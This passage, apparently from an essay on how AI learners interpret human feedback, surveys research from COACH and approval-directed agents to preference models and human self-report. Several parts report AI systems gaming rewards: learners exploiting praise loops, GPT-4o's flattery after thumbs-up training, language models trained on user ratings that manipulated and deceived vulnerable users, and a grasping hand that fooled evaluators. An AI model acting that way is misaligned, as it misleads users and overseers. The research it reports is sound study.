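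The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports this formula. An "alright" dog that took its usual detour performed as well as usual, so its advantage was 0, yet people punished it. The formula also predicts harsher treatment for a good dog that had got worse than for the "alright" dog, but the data show no reliable difference. Perhaps people compared the dog partly with its past and partly with the perfect route. The evidence for a positive response to the improving dog was also fairly weak by itself (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test), although the difference between that dog and the other two was clearer.

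Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses a press to change the learner's behaviour directly, without first building a model of what the person will approve of. After a press f, it changes the program's adjustable settings θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action the learner took, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change the settings to make that action more likely, and α controls the size of the change. A positive press therefore makes the action more likely, a negative press makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the fact that common actions get more presses simply because they happen more often.

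The brief "yes, still right" that caused problems for TAMER does no harm here, because any positive press strengthens the action. The feedback also doesn't have to equal the advantage exactly. An owner who takes 3 points off every response in a given situation will, on average, teach the same behaviour as one who doesn't, because the deduction is the same for all actions.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following the ball, backing away from it, or travelling back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and each behaviour took less than two minutes to train. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. On the back-and-forth task, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. For the other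 task, driving to the cylinder, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it there, and then rewarded the whole trip with one press, but TAMER can't apply a press to such a long series of actions. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the teaching strategies that COACH supports, so an ordinary owner might get worse results.

COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that a press can affect more than the latest action. On the robot, an ordinary press of +1 or −1 used a trace that lost half its strength in about half a second. A +4 button used a trace that took almost four minutes to lose half its strength, so one press could reinforce a long sequence of actions.

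These traces bring back some of the problems of reward. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed what COACH does when the teacher follows a different rule from the one it was built for. They found that it could settle on inferior behaviour under all three kinds of feedback they considered: the immediate reward for an action, a score of 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, and the advantage. One cause is that COACH ignores the discount rate. At a rate of 0.95, 1.5 tidy cups ten moves from now are worth only 0.90 of a tidy cup now, so the owner prefers one tidy cup now. A program that ignores discounting will choose the 1.5 cups later.

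Shah and colleagues propose a corrected version, E-COACH, in which the trace never fades and later feedback counts for less. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback if the teacher is perfectly consistent. For the immediate reward and the advantage, they do this by showing that the average update matches that of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximising total reward. The program may therefore still stop at behaviour that no small change would improve.

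The proof for correct and incorrect actions holds only if the teacher gives a 1 for every correct action, including standing still once the cup is in the cupboard. If the owner presses +1 at every step while the robot stands there, the presses are worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, more than the 10.8 from circling. If she stops pressing because the job is done, as most people would, circling is again worth more, and the algorithm is unsafe.

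### A message about what to do

All the programs so far connect a press to something the learner has already done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people training a simulated robot with rewards also used them to guide what it did next. A person who wanted the robot to pick up a bowl might reward the bowl before the robot had touched it. A program that treats every press as feedback on past actions will credit whatever the robot was doing just before, such as turning its head. In a second study, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that it could accept guidance, and it learned better on several measures.

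A press can also be a message about the task as a whole. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that assumes the teacher has some target behaviour in mind and uses each press as a clue to what it is. The learner starts with a list of possible target behaviours and applies Bayes' rule, as in the example of the plates and the papers:

P(target | history) ∝ P(target) × P(press 1 | target) × P(press 2 | target) × …

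The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In the cup example, suppose people approve of correct moves and disapprove of incorrect ones 90% of the time. The target "Put the cup away and leave it there" agrees with all four presses, so their probability under it is 0.9⁴. "Keep moving the cup in and out" agrees with the first three but not the −1, so their probability is 0.9³ × 0.1. The presses therefore multiply the odds of the first target over the second by nine. Further rounds of the loop that traps a reward maximiser would give this learner more evidence for the first target.

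Ho and colleagues used such loops to find out whether people teach as if the learner treats presses as incentives or as messages. A teacher who thinks of her presses as incentives should avoid creating loops, or remove them when a learner starts to exploit them, while a teacher who thinks of them as messages has no reason to worry about loops.

In the first experiment, 39 people helped train a "school" of 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. Each dog took one step on a grid of nine tiles, so that the 24 steps covered every possible move, and the participant responded on a scale from a shock (−1) to treats (+1). Of the 39 people, 36 gave responses that would let a dog gain more reward than punishment by walking in a loop, even when the researchers used each person's own judgement of which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would like. One six-step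 loop, which went up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20.

Shocks and treats might seem like incentives, and scolding and praise like messages, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 more people and tested the two kinds of feedback separately. The results were almost the same, with loops in the responses of 36 of the 40 people who used physical rewards and punishments and 35 of the 40 who used words.

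However, people didn't all mean the same thing by a press. Fifteen of the 39 people in the first group judged whether each move was right or wrong, as the researchers had expected. Another 16 judged the type of tile the dog stepped onto, rewarding the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 had correctly described the task beforehand, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it. A program that interpreted their praise as "this was the right move" would learn to walk away from the house.

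A second set of experiments followed a single dog that improved over several days, regardless of what the participant did. In one version, 37 people saw it perform perfectly for two days before it walked the six-step tour, which still earned an average of +0.67. In another, 41 people saw seven perfect days first, and the average fell to +0.19, which was not distinguishable from 0. People still rewarded the correct intermediate steps, but less generously. Ho and colleagues count this as support for communication, since the rewards never disappeared. The result also fits the idea behind COACH, that praise fades as good behaviour becomes normal, and it suggests that some loops would weaken if training went on long enough.

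The third set tested what happens when the learner actually exploits the loop. In each of three studies, 180 people trained one of six learning programs over ten simulated days. Four of the programs maximised rewards and two inferred the target behaviour. People taught all six to stay on the path. They usually taught the two inferring programs to go into the house as well, but the reward maximisers tended to linger on the path collecting praise. Computer simulations had already shown that all six could learn the whole task from a teacher who used rewards as incentives.

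Participants could see programs exploiting their praise, but they did not cut back on it. In some comparisons, they praised those programs slightly more. The better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people did at training it. The results were similar when the learner was a 4-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the carpet.

These were small virtual worlds, and the participants knew there was no real dog or child. Someone who lives with a robot for a year might work out how it uses her presses. But ten rounds of visible failure were not enough for the participants to do so, and few designers of consumer products would want to rely on their customers understanding reward cycles.

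### The thumbs buttons in ChatGPT

OpenAI ran into a related problem in late April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

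OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the buttons. The users did nothing wrong. Someone who presses thumbs up after a warm, encouraging answer may be accurately reporting that she liked it. The press is misleading only when training treats it as evidence that the answer was good for her, or that she would want every answer to be like that.

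Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning to get good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to earn approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target those users while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all conversations would hardly reveal the problem. Additional safety training and filtering by another language model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, or may notice sooner, so the experiment is better evidence of what this kind of training can produce than of how often it happens.

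### Evidence of the goal, or the goal itself

The cup loop comes from adding up presses over time, but flattery can arise without a loop. In both cases, the program treats the press as the goal. It could instead treat the press as evidence of a goal that exists whether or not anyone presses a button.

Suppose a robot has to file the papers on a table. It pushes them into a drawer instead, and the owner, seeing a clear table, presses thumbs up. If the robot's goal is to get presses, it has succeeded and should use the drawer again. A robot that treats the press as evidence of what the owner wants has to work out why she pressed. If it later learns that she can't see into the drawer, it can conclude that her press was weak evidence about where she wants her papers, provided that its designer has allowed it to revise the meaning of earlier feedback. A robot that maximises presses has no use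 for this discovery, except perhaps to choose where to hide things.

TAMER avoids the cup loop but would still choose the drawer, because it picks the action with the best predicted response, and the predicted response to the drawer is a thumbs up. COACH would also become more likely to choose the drawer after each approving press. Even a program that infers a target behaviour may conclude that the drawer is correct if it interprets presses on the assumption that people always approve of correct moves. But a designer can correct that interpretation without changing the program's goal.

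A program that learns to predict presses accurately won't necessarily find the right reading of them, because accuracy tends to favour treating the press as the goal. Suppose the program is considering two hypotheses about the owner of the papers. Under the first, she wants them filed, and she presses thumbs up 90% of the time if they are filed and 10% of the time if they aren't. Under the second, only the press counts, and it comes 90% of the time when the table looks clear. The program starts out 99% confident in the first hypothesis. It then puts papers in the drawer three times without filing them, and gets three thumbs up. The probability of those three presses is 0.1³ under the first hypothesis and 0.9³ under the second, a ratio of 1 to 729. The program's confidence in the first hypothesis falls to 12%, even though that hypothesis was right about her goal.

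It failed because its account of her pressing was too simple. With the assumption that she presses when she *believes* the papers are filed, it would have predicted the three presses as well as its rival did, and the program would have stayed at 99%. So the designer can prevent this failure by describing the owner's mistakes, but only the mistakes that somebody has thought of. The rival needs no such description because it is only about presses. It can fit the result whether she is flattered, tired or fooled, or the robot presses the button with its own arm. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's useless explanation in which a person gets a reward for whatever she does. More data of the same kind can't rule it out, because all the data are presses.

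Arbital's *Approval directed agents* proposes changing what the program predicts. Its agent, Arthur, estimates how a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Most of the time, Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. He would presumably look in the drawer if he thought about it for a few hours, so Arthur would file the papers. *Approval directed agents* also claims that mistakes would do less damage than a wrong goal. If Hugh considers actions lazily, Arthur will behave lazily too, but it won't use all its ability to pursue a distorted version of Hugh's wishes.

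However, nobody can record what Hugh would have said after hours of thought, so Arthur has to infer it from the hasty ratings Hugh actually gives, which again requires an interpretation. A further problem, acknowledged in the proposal, is that an agent maximising approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. The proposed remedy is for Arthur to choose the steps in its own reasoning by approval as well, on the grounds that Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his blind spots. The proposal leaves open whether anyone can build a capable system that works this way at every level of its reasoning.

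Even if Hugh is honest and careful, he has to decide what his ratings mean. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under it, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Hugh could give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, which is the only kind of rating a pair of thumbs buttons offers. Crossing would then have an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour 0.01, so Arthur would cross. If Hugh instead gave a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, the expected rating for crossing would drop to about −0.01, and Arthur would take the detour.

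## Comparisons, demonstrations, instructions and facial expressions

Unlike Hugh, who had to decide what numbers to use in his ratings, people making comparisons only have to say which of two options they prefer. A program that learns a task this way typically shows someone two short clips of a machine at work, records which one she picks, and looks for a reward function that makes her choices likely. The program still has to assume something about what she is comparing.

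### What people compare in two clips

The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with more total reward. The Boltzmann-rational formula then compares the two totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this assumption in nearly all recent work, and proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best available decisions. They call this distance regret. If chance plays no part in the task,

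regret = best total available at the start − (reward during the clip + best total still available at the end)

A clip that contains only the best decisions has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it.

Suppose a robot holding a cup is three steps from the cupboard. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for putting the cup away, so the highest total it can get is 7. The only two crumbs on the floor are in the other direction, and it gains 1 point for sweeping up each one. In clip A, the robot takes two steps away from the cupboard and sweeps up both crumbs. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the cupboard. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.

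| | Clip A (crumbs) | Clip B (towards the cupboard) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best total still available at the end | 5 | 9 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

With β at 1, the total-reward model gives an 88% probability that the owner will pick clip A, and the regret model gives the same probability that she will pick clip B. If she picks B, a program that uses the total-reward model has to attribute her choice to what happened during the clips. It might infer that she dislikes having crumbs swept up, or that she enjoys watching the robot walk towards cupboards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mistake, in which a program treats a measure of how good each decision was as if it were the reward.

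Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has more total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but they expect most people to prefer the second.

To find out whether the regret model or the total-reward model fits real choices better, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van earns or loses money as it crosses a grid. They then asked them to compare clips of the van, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, which the total-reward model can't explain. The regret model gave a typical probability of about 57% to the answer the person chose, compared with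 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing (average cross-entropy losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The regret model is therefore better at predicting people's choices, but neither model predicts them very well. When the comparisons were used to train programs, both models led to near-optimal driving if there was plenty of data, and the regret model did so more often if there was little.

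The total-reward model also has a problem with tasks that end when the robot reaches its goal. If the reward for each move is −1, the robot should hurry to the cupboard, but if it is +1, the robot should keep moving and never get there. Changing the reward from −1 to +1 raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the model predicts the same choices either way. A program that uses this model could process any number of these comparisons without learning whether the robot should finish the job. The regret model doesn't have this problem, because the best decision changes with the reward.

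However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when they know little about the task. It also assumes that they ignore luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, but people may well prefer a clip of the winner celebrating to a clip of someone who kept her money.

### Training people to fit the model

A designer can also try to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a similar delivery game. Everyone learned the same rewards, so the experiments changed how people expressed their preferences, not what they were supposed to want.

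In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Both displays moved people's choices significantly towards the corresponding model. The method isn't practical, though, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the program is trying to learn.

In another experiment, groups of 10 people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. Their choices also moved significantly towards the model they had learned. Other groups had the same training and then judged clips from an unfamiliar spaceship game. Training in total reward still affected their choices, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people found regret tiring to calculate, and the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve people's choices, since untrained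 people already followed the regret model more closely than the trained group followed the total-reward model.

The easiest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the total-reward model. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, people moved significantly towards the regret model when the question was meant to make them consider where the van ended up. These groups had only 9 or 10 people each, so the results are better evidence that wording matters than of which wording to use.

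In most of the experiments, programs also learned better reward functions from the people whose answers the researchers had influenced. The researchers conclude that all the training had this effect, but their results include an exception. People trained in total reward followed that model more closely than untrained people did, yet the program learned a worse reward function from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that some reward functions can't be identified under that model. Getting people to conform to an interpretation doesn't help if their answers then lack information the program needs.

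This kind of training turns a familiar habit into a defined code, like the panel with the printed card described earlier. It is probably most useful for long tasks. Most language model training treats each answer as a single decision, which largely removes the differences between the models of comparison.

### Approval based on a false belief

Both models assume that the person knows what happened in the clips. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a case that Amodei and colleagues reported in 2017, in which a program was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they gave the program positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

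Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believes the machine did, and treating her feedback as a judgement of that behaviour. If she approves because she thinks the hand is holding the ball, the program should learn that she wants the ball held. The same idea applies to the owner in the previous section, who presses thumbs up because she believes her papers are filed.

In their formal account, people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Each feature has a value to the evaluator, which the program doesn't know at first:

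her score = sum of (how strongly she believes each feature is present × its value to her)

true value = sum of (how strongly each feature is actually present × its value to her)

The program uses her scores and beliefs to work out the values of the features, then applies those values to what really happened. For example, suppose there are two features, holding the ball and being near it, and she scores three clips:

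| What happens | What she believes | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| The hand holds the ball | Holding and near | 10 |
| The hand stops in front of the ball and hides the gap | Holding and near | 10 |
| The hand stops beside the ball with a visible gap | Near | 0 |

The clip with the visible gap shows that being near the ball is worth nothing to her on its own, so holding the ball must be worth 10. The program can then infer that the clip with the hidden gap deserved a 0, even though she gave it a 10. Without the visible gap, the program could infer only that holding the ball and being near it were worth 10 together, not how the 10 was divided between them.

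Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs "complete" if her feedback is enough to determine the value of every possible behaviour. This is guaranteed if adding and scaling the combinations of features she believes she saw can produce every combination that can really occur. They give the example of someone who evaluates computer code but never notices the security holes in it. Her scores are the same whether she hates security holes or likes them, so a program could learn from them to write code with holes. Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a hole would settle the question, even if she still missed the hole in another piece.

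The method requires the designer to have a list of the features that matter to the evaluator, a way to measure which of them are present, and an account of what the evaluator believes after seeing each example. A program can easily check whether a simulated hand is touching the ball, but it is much harder to check whether a long mathematical proof is correct, and evaluators are likely to be mistaken on tasks like the proof.

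Lang and Forré accept that an exact model of human beliefs is unrealistic. They prove that a broader model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data, because these may already represent many of the concepts that people use. This suggestion is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show that the method works with real evaluators.

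### Showing a task and simply doing it

People demonstrating a task may act differently to teach a learner they know is watching, just as people who press feedback buttons do. The learner may therefore be wrong to make the obvious assumption that the person is doing the task as well as she can, apart from some mistakes.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route. Someone showing the robot where it may walk will always take the grass, because the robot would learn nothing new from seeing them take the pavement. If the grass is forbidden, both people will take the pavement.

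Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, and then sees its owner take the pavement. Under a literal interpretation, she is simply doing the task. She would take the pavement with probability 0.5 if the grass were allowed and 1 if it were forbidden, so the probability that the grass is allowed falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. Under a pedagogic interpretation, she is teaching and would have taken the grass if it were allowed, so the probability falls to 0.

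If the person was teaching, the literal interpretation leaves the robot more uncertain than it needs to be, but if she was just going somewhere, the pedagogic interpretation makes it certain of something that may be false.

Milli and Dragan prove that using the pedagogic interpretation for someone who isn't teaching is always at least as bad as using the literal interpretation for someone who is. This holds for any task in which the person and the robot benefit from the same outcomes. The argument has two steps:

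- The literal robot is designed to respond as well as possible to a person who is simply doing the task, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with her.
- Teaching is designed to help the literal robot, so the literal robot does at least as well with a person who is teaching as with one who isn't.

A literal robot with a teacher provably does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't teaching. The proof assumes that people's attempts to teach don't make things worse for a literal learner, and that the robot makes the best use of whichever interpretation it has.

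Real people may not fit these assumptions, so Milli and Dragan used demonstrations by 60 people from an experiment that Ho and colleagues published in 2016. The participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid's tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also get the points the learner earned later. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles, which makes little sense except as teaching.

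A program then had to work out from each demonstration which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic program did significantly worse with people who were simply doing the task than the literal program did with people who were teaching. The literal program also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were teaching, but that difference was not statistically significant.

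One reason is that people asked to teach don't all do it the way the pedagogic model expects. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were simply doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic program's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal program's hardly changed. That fall doesn't fully explain the result, because the pedagogic program would still have been ahead. The real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too.

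Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic program a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour. The mixture predicted people's demonstrations much better, but the program's inferences about goals didn't improve. Milli and Dragan also constructed a small example in which a more accurate model of behaviour leads to worse inferences. The program starts by treating two goals as equally likely, although one is twice as common in the data. People take a certain action a third of the time under either goal, so a program with an accurate model learns nothing from it. A program that wrongly associates the action with the more common goal does better, because this error offsets the error in its starting assumption. Designers therefore have to test a program's inferences about goals as well as its predictions of behaviour.

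For a household robot, interpreting demonstrations literally looks like the safer default unless there is good evidence that its owner is teaching and of how she teaches. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, perhaps by keeping them simple enough for people to know what the robot will learn from a demonstration.

### Telling a learner what to do and describing what is valuable

An instruction seems to need less interpretation than a demonstration because it specifies the action, but a robot still has to infer what the person would want in other situations. A robot told to "put that cup in the cupboard" can't tell from that alone what to do with a plate, or whether its owner would want the same thing in the middle of dinner. "I like a clear table after meals" is less specific about the cup but applies to many more situations.

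Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call the first kind of sentence an instruction and the second a description. An instruction tells the learner which action to take, while a description gives it information about the reward function. They argue that a helpful speaker chooses between them according to how many decisions the learner will make before it gets more help. They call this number the horizon, H:

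usefulness = (1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later situations

Suppose the instruction about the cup earns the robot a reward of 2 now but doesn't help with later decisions, which it makes at random for an average reward of 0. The description earns 1.5 now, because the robot may choose a slightly worse place for the cup, and an average of 0.8 on each later decision. The instruction is better if the robot makes only one decision, but over four decisions the instruction earns an average of 0.5 per decision and the description about 0.98.

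To see whether people choose their words in this way, Sumers and colleagues asked participants to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value depended on features such as its colour and whether it had spots. The guides could see the patch a tourist was about to visit, and knew whether the tourist would then visit 0, 1 or 3 other patches, which the guides couldn't see. They could either instruct the tourist to pick a particular mushroom or describe how valuable a feature was. The 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice. All but three of these participants used both instructions and descriptions, and they generally preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for tourists visiting more.

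A robot can therefore learn from whether a person gives an instruction or a description. If the owner tells a robot to put one cup away, she may be thinking only about that cup, and the robot should be cautious about applying the instruction elsewhere. If she describes what she likes, she probably expects the robot to use the information again. Sumers and colleagues built a program that used Bayes' rule to infer both the horizon the speaker had in mind and the values of the features. Tourists who followed its conclusions would earn an average of 0.94 in future patches, slightly more than with a similar program that was told the true horizon (0.93). Both programs did better than one that took the advice literally. The program that inferred the horizon also did better than programs that always assumed a short one or always assumed a long one.

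Like Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot, this program assumes that people are trying to help it learn, but it treats how far ahead they are thinking as uncertain. The result suggests that assuming people are helpful can be less risky when the program allows for differences in how far ahead they think.

The participants also departed from the theory by regularly giving true values even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more. According to the theory, a speaker who cares only about the tourist's earnings should sometimes exaggerate, for instance by saying spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, so that the tourist won't overlook them. A program that expects people to be honest could draw stronger conclusions from their descriptions.

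The participants chose their advice from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions with fixed meanings. At home, an owner might say "could you tidy up a bit?", and the robot would first have to work out what counts as tidy and how much tidying the owner wants.

### Smiles as a goal

A smile seems to show that a person is happy with what has just happened. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed using such signs to give very intelligent machines good values. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more capable machines, which would be rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness.

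Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming an unreasonably poor implementation of the idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognise human expressions better than people do today, and people can easily tell a human being from a microscopic picture of a smile.

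Yudkowsky answered that the training examples don't determine which category the machine learns. Photographs of happy people are also examples of smile-shaped objects. The two categories can match on every picture in the training set and still differ on things that only a very powerful machine could make. A more intelligent machine might be able to identify the category its designers meant, but it would not necessarily pursue it.

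Hibbard is right that a competent designer would test the recogniser on things other than ordinary photographs, and the molecular faces are an extreme example. But his reply deals mainly with recognition. Even if the recogniser were perfect and responded only to real human happiness, the machine could still produce that happiness with drugs or comforting lies. As with buttons, it would have less reason to do so if it treated smiles as evidence of what people want, but it would then need to interpret them.

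### Learning what a face says about a task

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People may also react late, react early to an event they see coming, or react to something else in the room. Cui and colleagues therefore recorded people's faces in a situation where they knew what the people wanted, and trained a program to learn how the expressions related to those wants, rather than deciding in advance what each expression meant.

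Seventeen people watched a simple game in which a bus drove around a grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the bus's score, so they had a reason to want it to do well. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the bus or to make facial expressions.

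Before training the program, six of the researchers tested whether they could read the faces themselves. Each watched one shortened recording of every viewer next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. Their average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.21, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. That is equivalent to ordering about 60% of the pairs of objects correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. One researcher scored below 0, and the best scored 0.57, or about 78% of pairs. Only the best researcher did significantly better than chance after a correction for the number of tests.

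So the faces contained information about the rewards, but most of these observers couldn't extract much of it. People read faces all their lives, but they can usually see what the other person is reacting to. Seven reactions were particularly helpful: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls.

Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to estimate the reward from facial and head movements over a short period. They report that it could rank events in the game from recorded reactions, and that live reactions could help the bus improve its driving. They also used the network to judge a robot arm's attempts to sort cans for recycling, which 14 of the viewers had watched. This was a first test of whether the network could work on a different task.

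The network could be used for this second task because it received only the viewers' movements, with no information about the bus or the cans. This also limits what it can learn. If a viewer smiles the same way when the bus collects a passenger and when it drives into a parked car, the network cannot distinguish the two events. The viewers had money at stake, so they probably found crashes less amusing. Someone watching her own robot drop a spoon might laugh, and a network trained on the paid viewers could record that as a success.

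## Finding out how people use a signal: asking them and testing them

A designer who wants to know what a button press means could ask the people who press the button. Asking is easy, and most people can give a reason. But psychologists have argued since at least the 1970s about how well people can explain their own behaviour, and the evidence suggests that their accuracy depends heavily on what they are asked.

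### Speaking a language and stating its rules

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* is a research agenda for machines that learn correct behaviour from imperfect feedback. Its main example is language. Fluent speakers can't state all the rules they follow, and the rules they can state have exceptions, but they recognise mistakes when they hear them.

A linguist who wants to know how English orders its adjectives asks speakers whether phrases like "a red big bus" sound right, and works out the rule from many such answers rather than asking speakers to state it. A designer can study a thumbs-up button the same way. He can show an owner a robot that has taken away the plates and left the papers, and ask whether she would press the button, instead of asking her what a thumbs up means.

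A reviewer of Demski's agenda, who signs as Jérémy, objects that language has no single correct usage. Journalism and fiction, for example, follow different norms that often conflict. Buttons may have no single correct usage either. An owner might press to encourage the robot while it learns a new task, then a month later press only for finished jobs, so no single rule would describe all her presses.

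An owner who is asked whether she would press the button in a particular case also has to predict her own behaviour, and she may be wrong. The linguist's method largely avoids this problem, because a speaker who hears "a red big bus" reacts to the phrase itself. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to other people, those people predicted that the presence of bystanders would not affect their own behaviour.

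### Wrong reasons for real choices

Participants in Latané and Darley's experiments also denied that the bystanders had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson collected many results like this and ran their own experiments on more ordinary decisions. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

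In another experiment, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a choice usually look for a plausible cause rather than look back at how they made it. The weave of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, but its place on a table is not. If they are right, a stranger should be able to explain a person's choice as well as that person can.

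Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by asking women to read a job applicant's file and rate her. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how each detail had affected their ratings, while outsiders who hadn't seen the file guessed how such details would affect ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For ratings of likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did about equally badly.

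Critics have since reanalysed these data and found clear evidence that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their experiments. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student who says she thought of Tide because her mother uses it may be partly right, since the word pair may not have been the only cause.

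The results still give reason to doubt people's explanations of why they pressed a button. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be especially blind to the effects of order, position and contrast. The virtual dog experiment described earlier found a contrast effect, in which people rewarded or punished the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before. If a robot's owner is asked why she pressed the button, she will probably talk about what the robot did and may not mention that it did worse the day before.

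### Swapped choices

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people notice when they receive something other than what they chose. Participants looked at pairs of faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then showed them the chosen picture and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other picture. Participants reported only 13% of these swaps. After most of the unreported swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The researchers named this effect "choice blindness". *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

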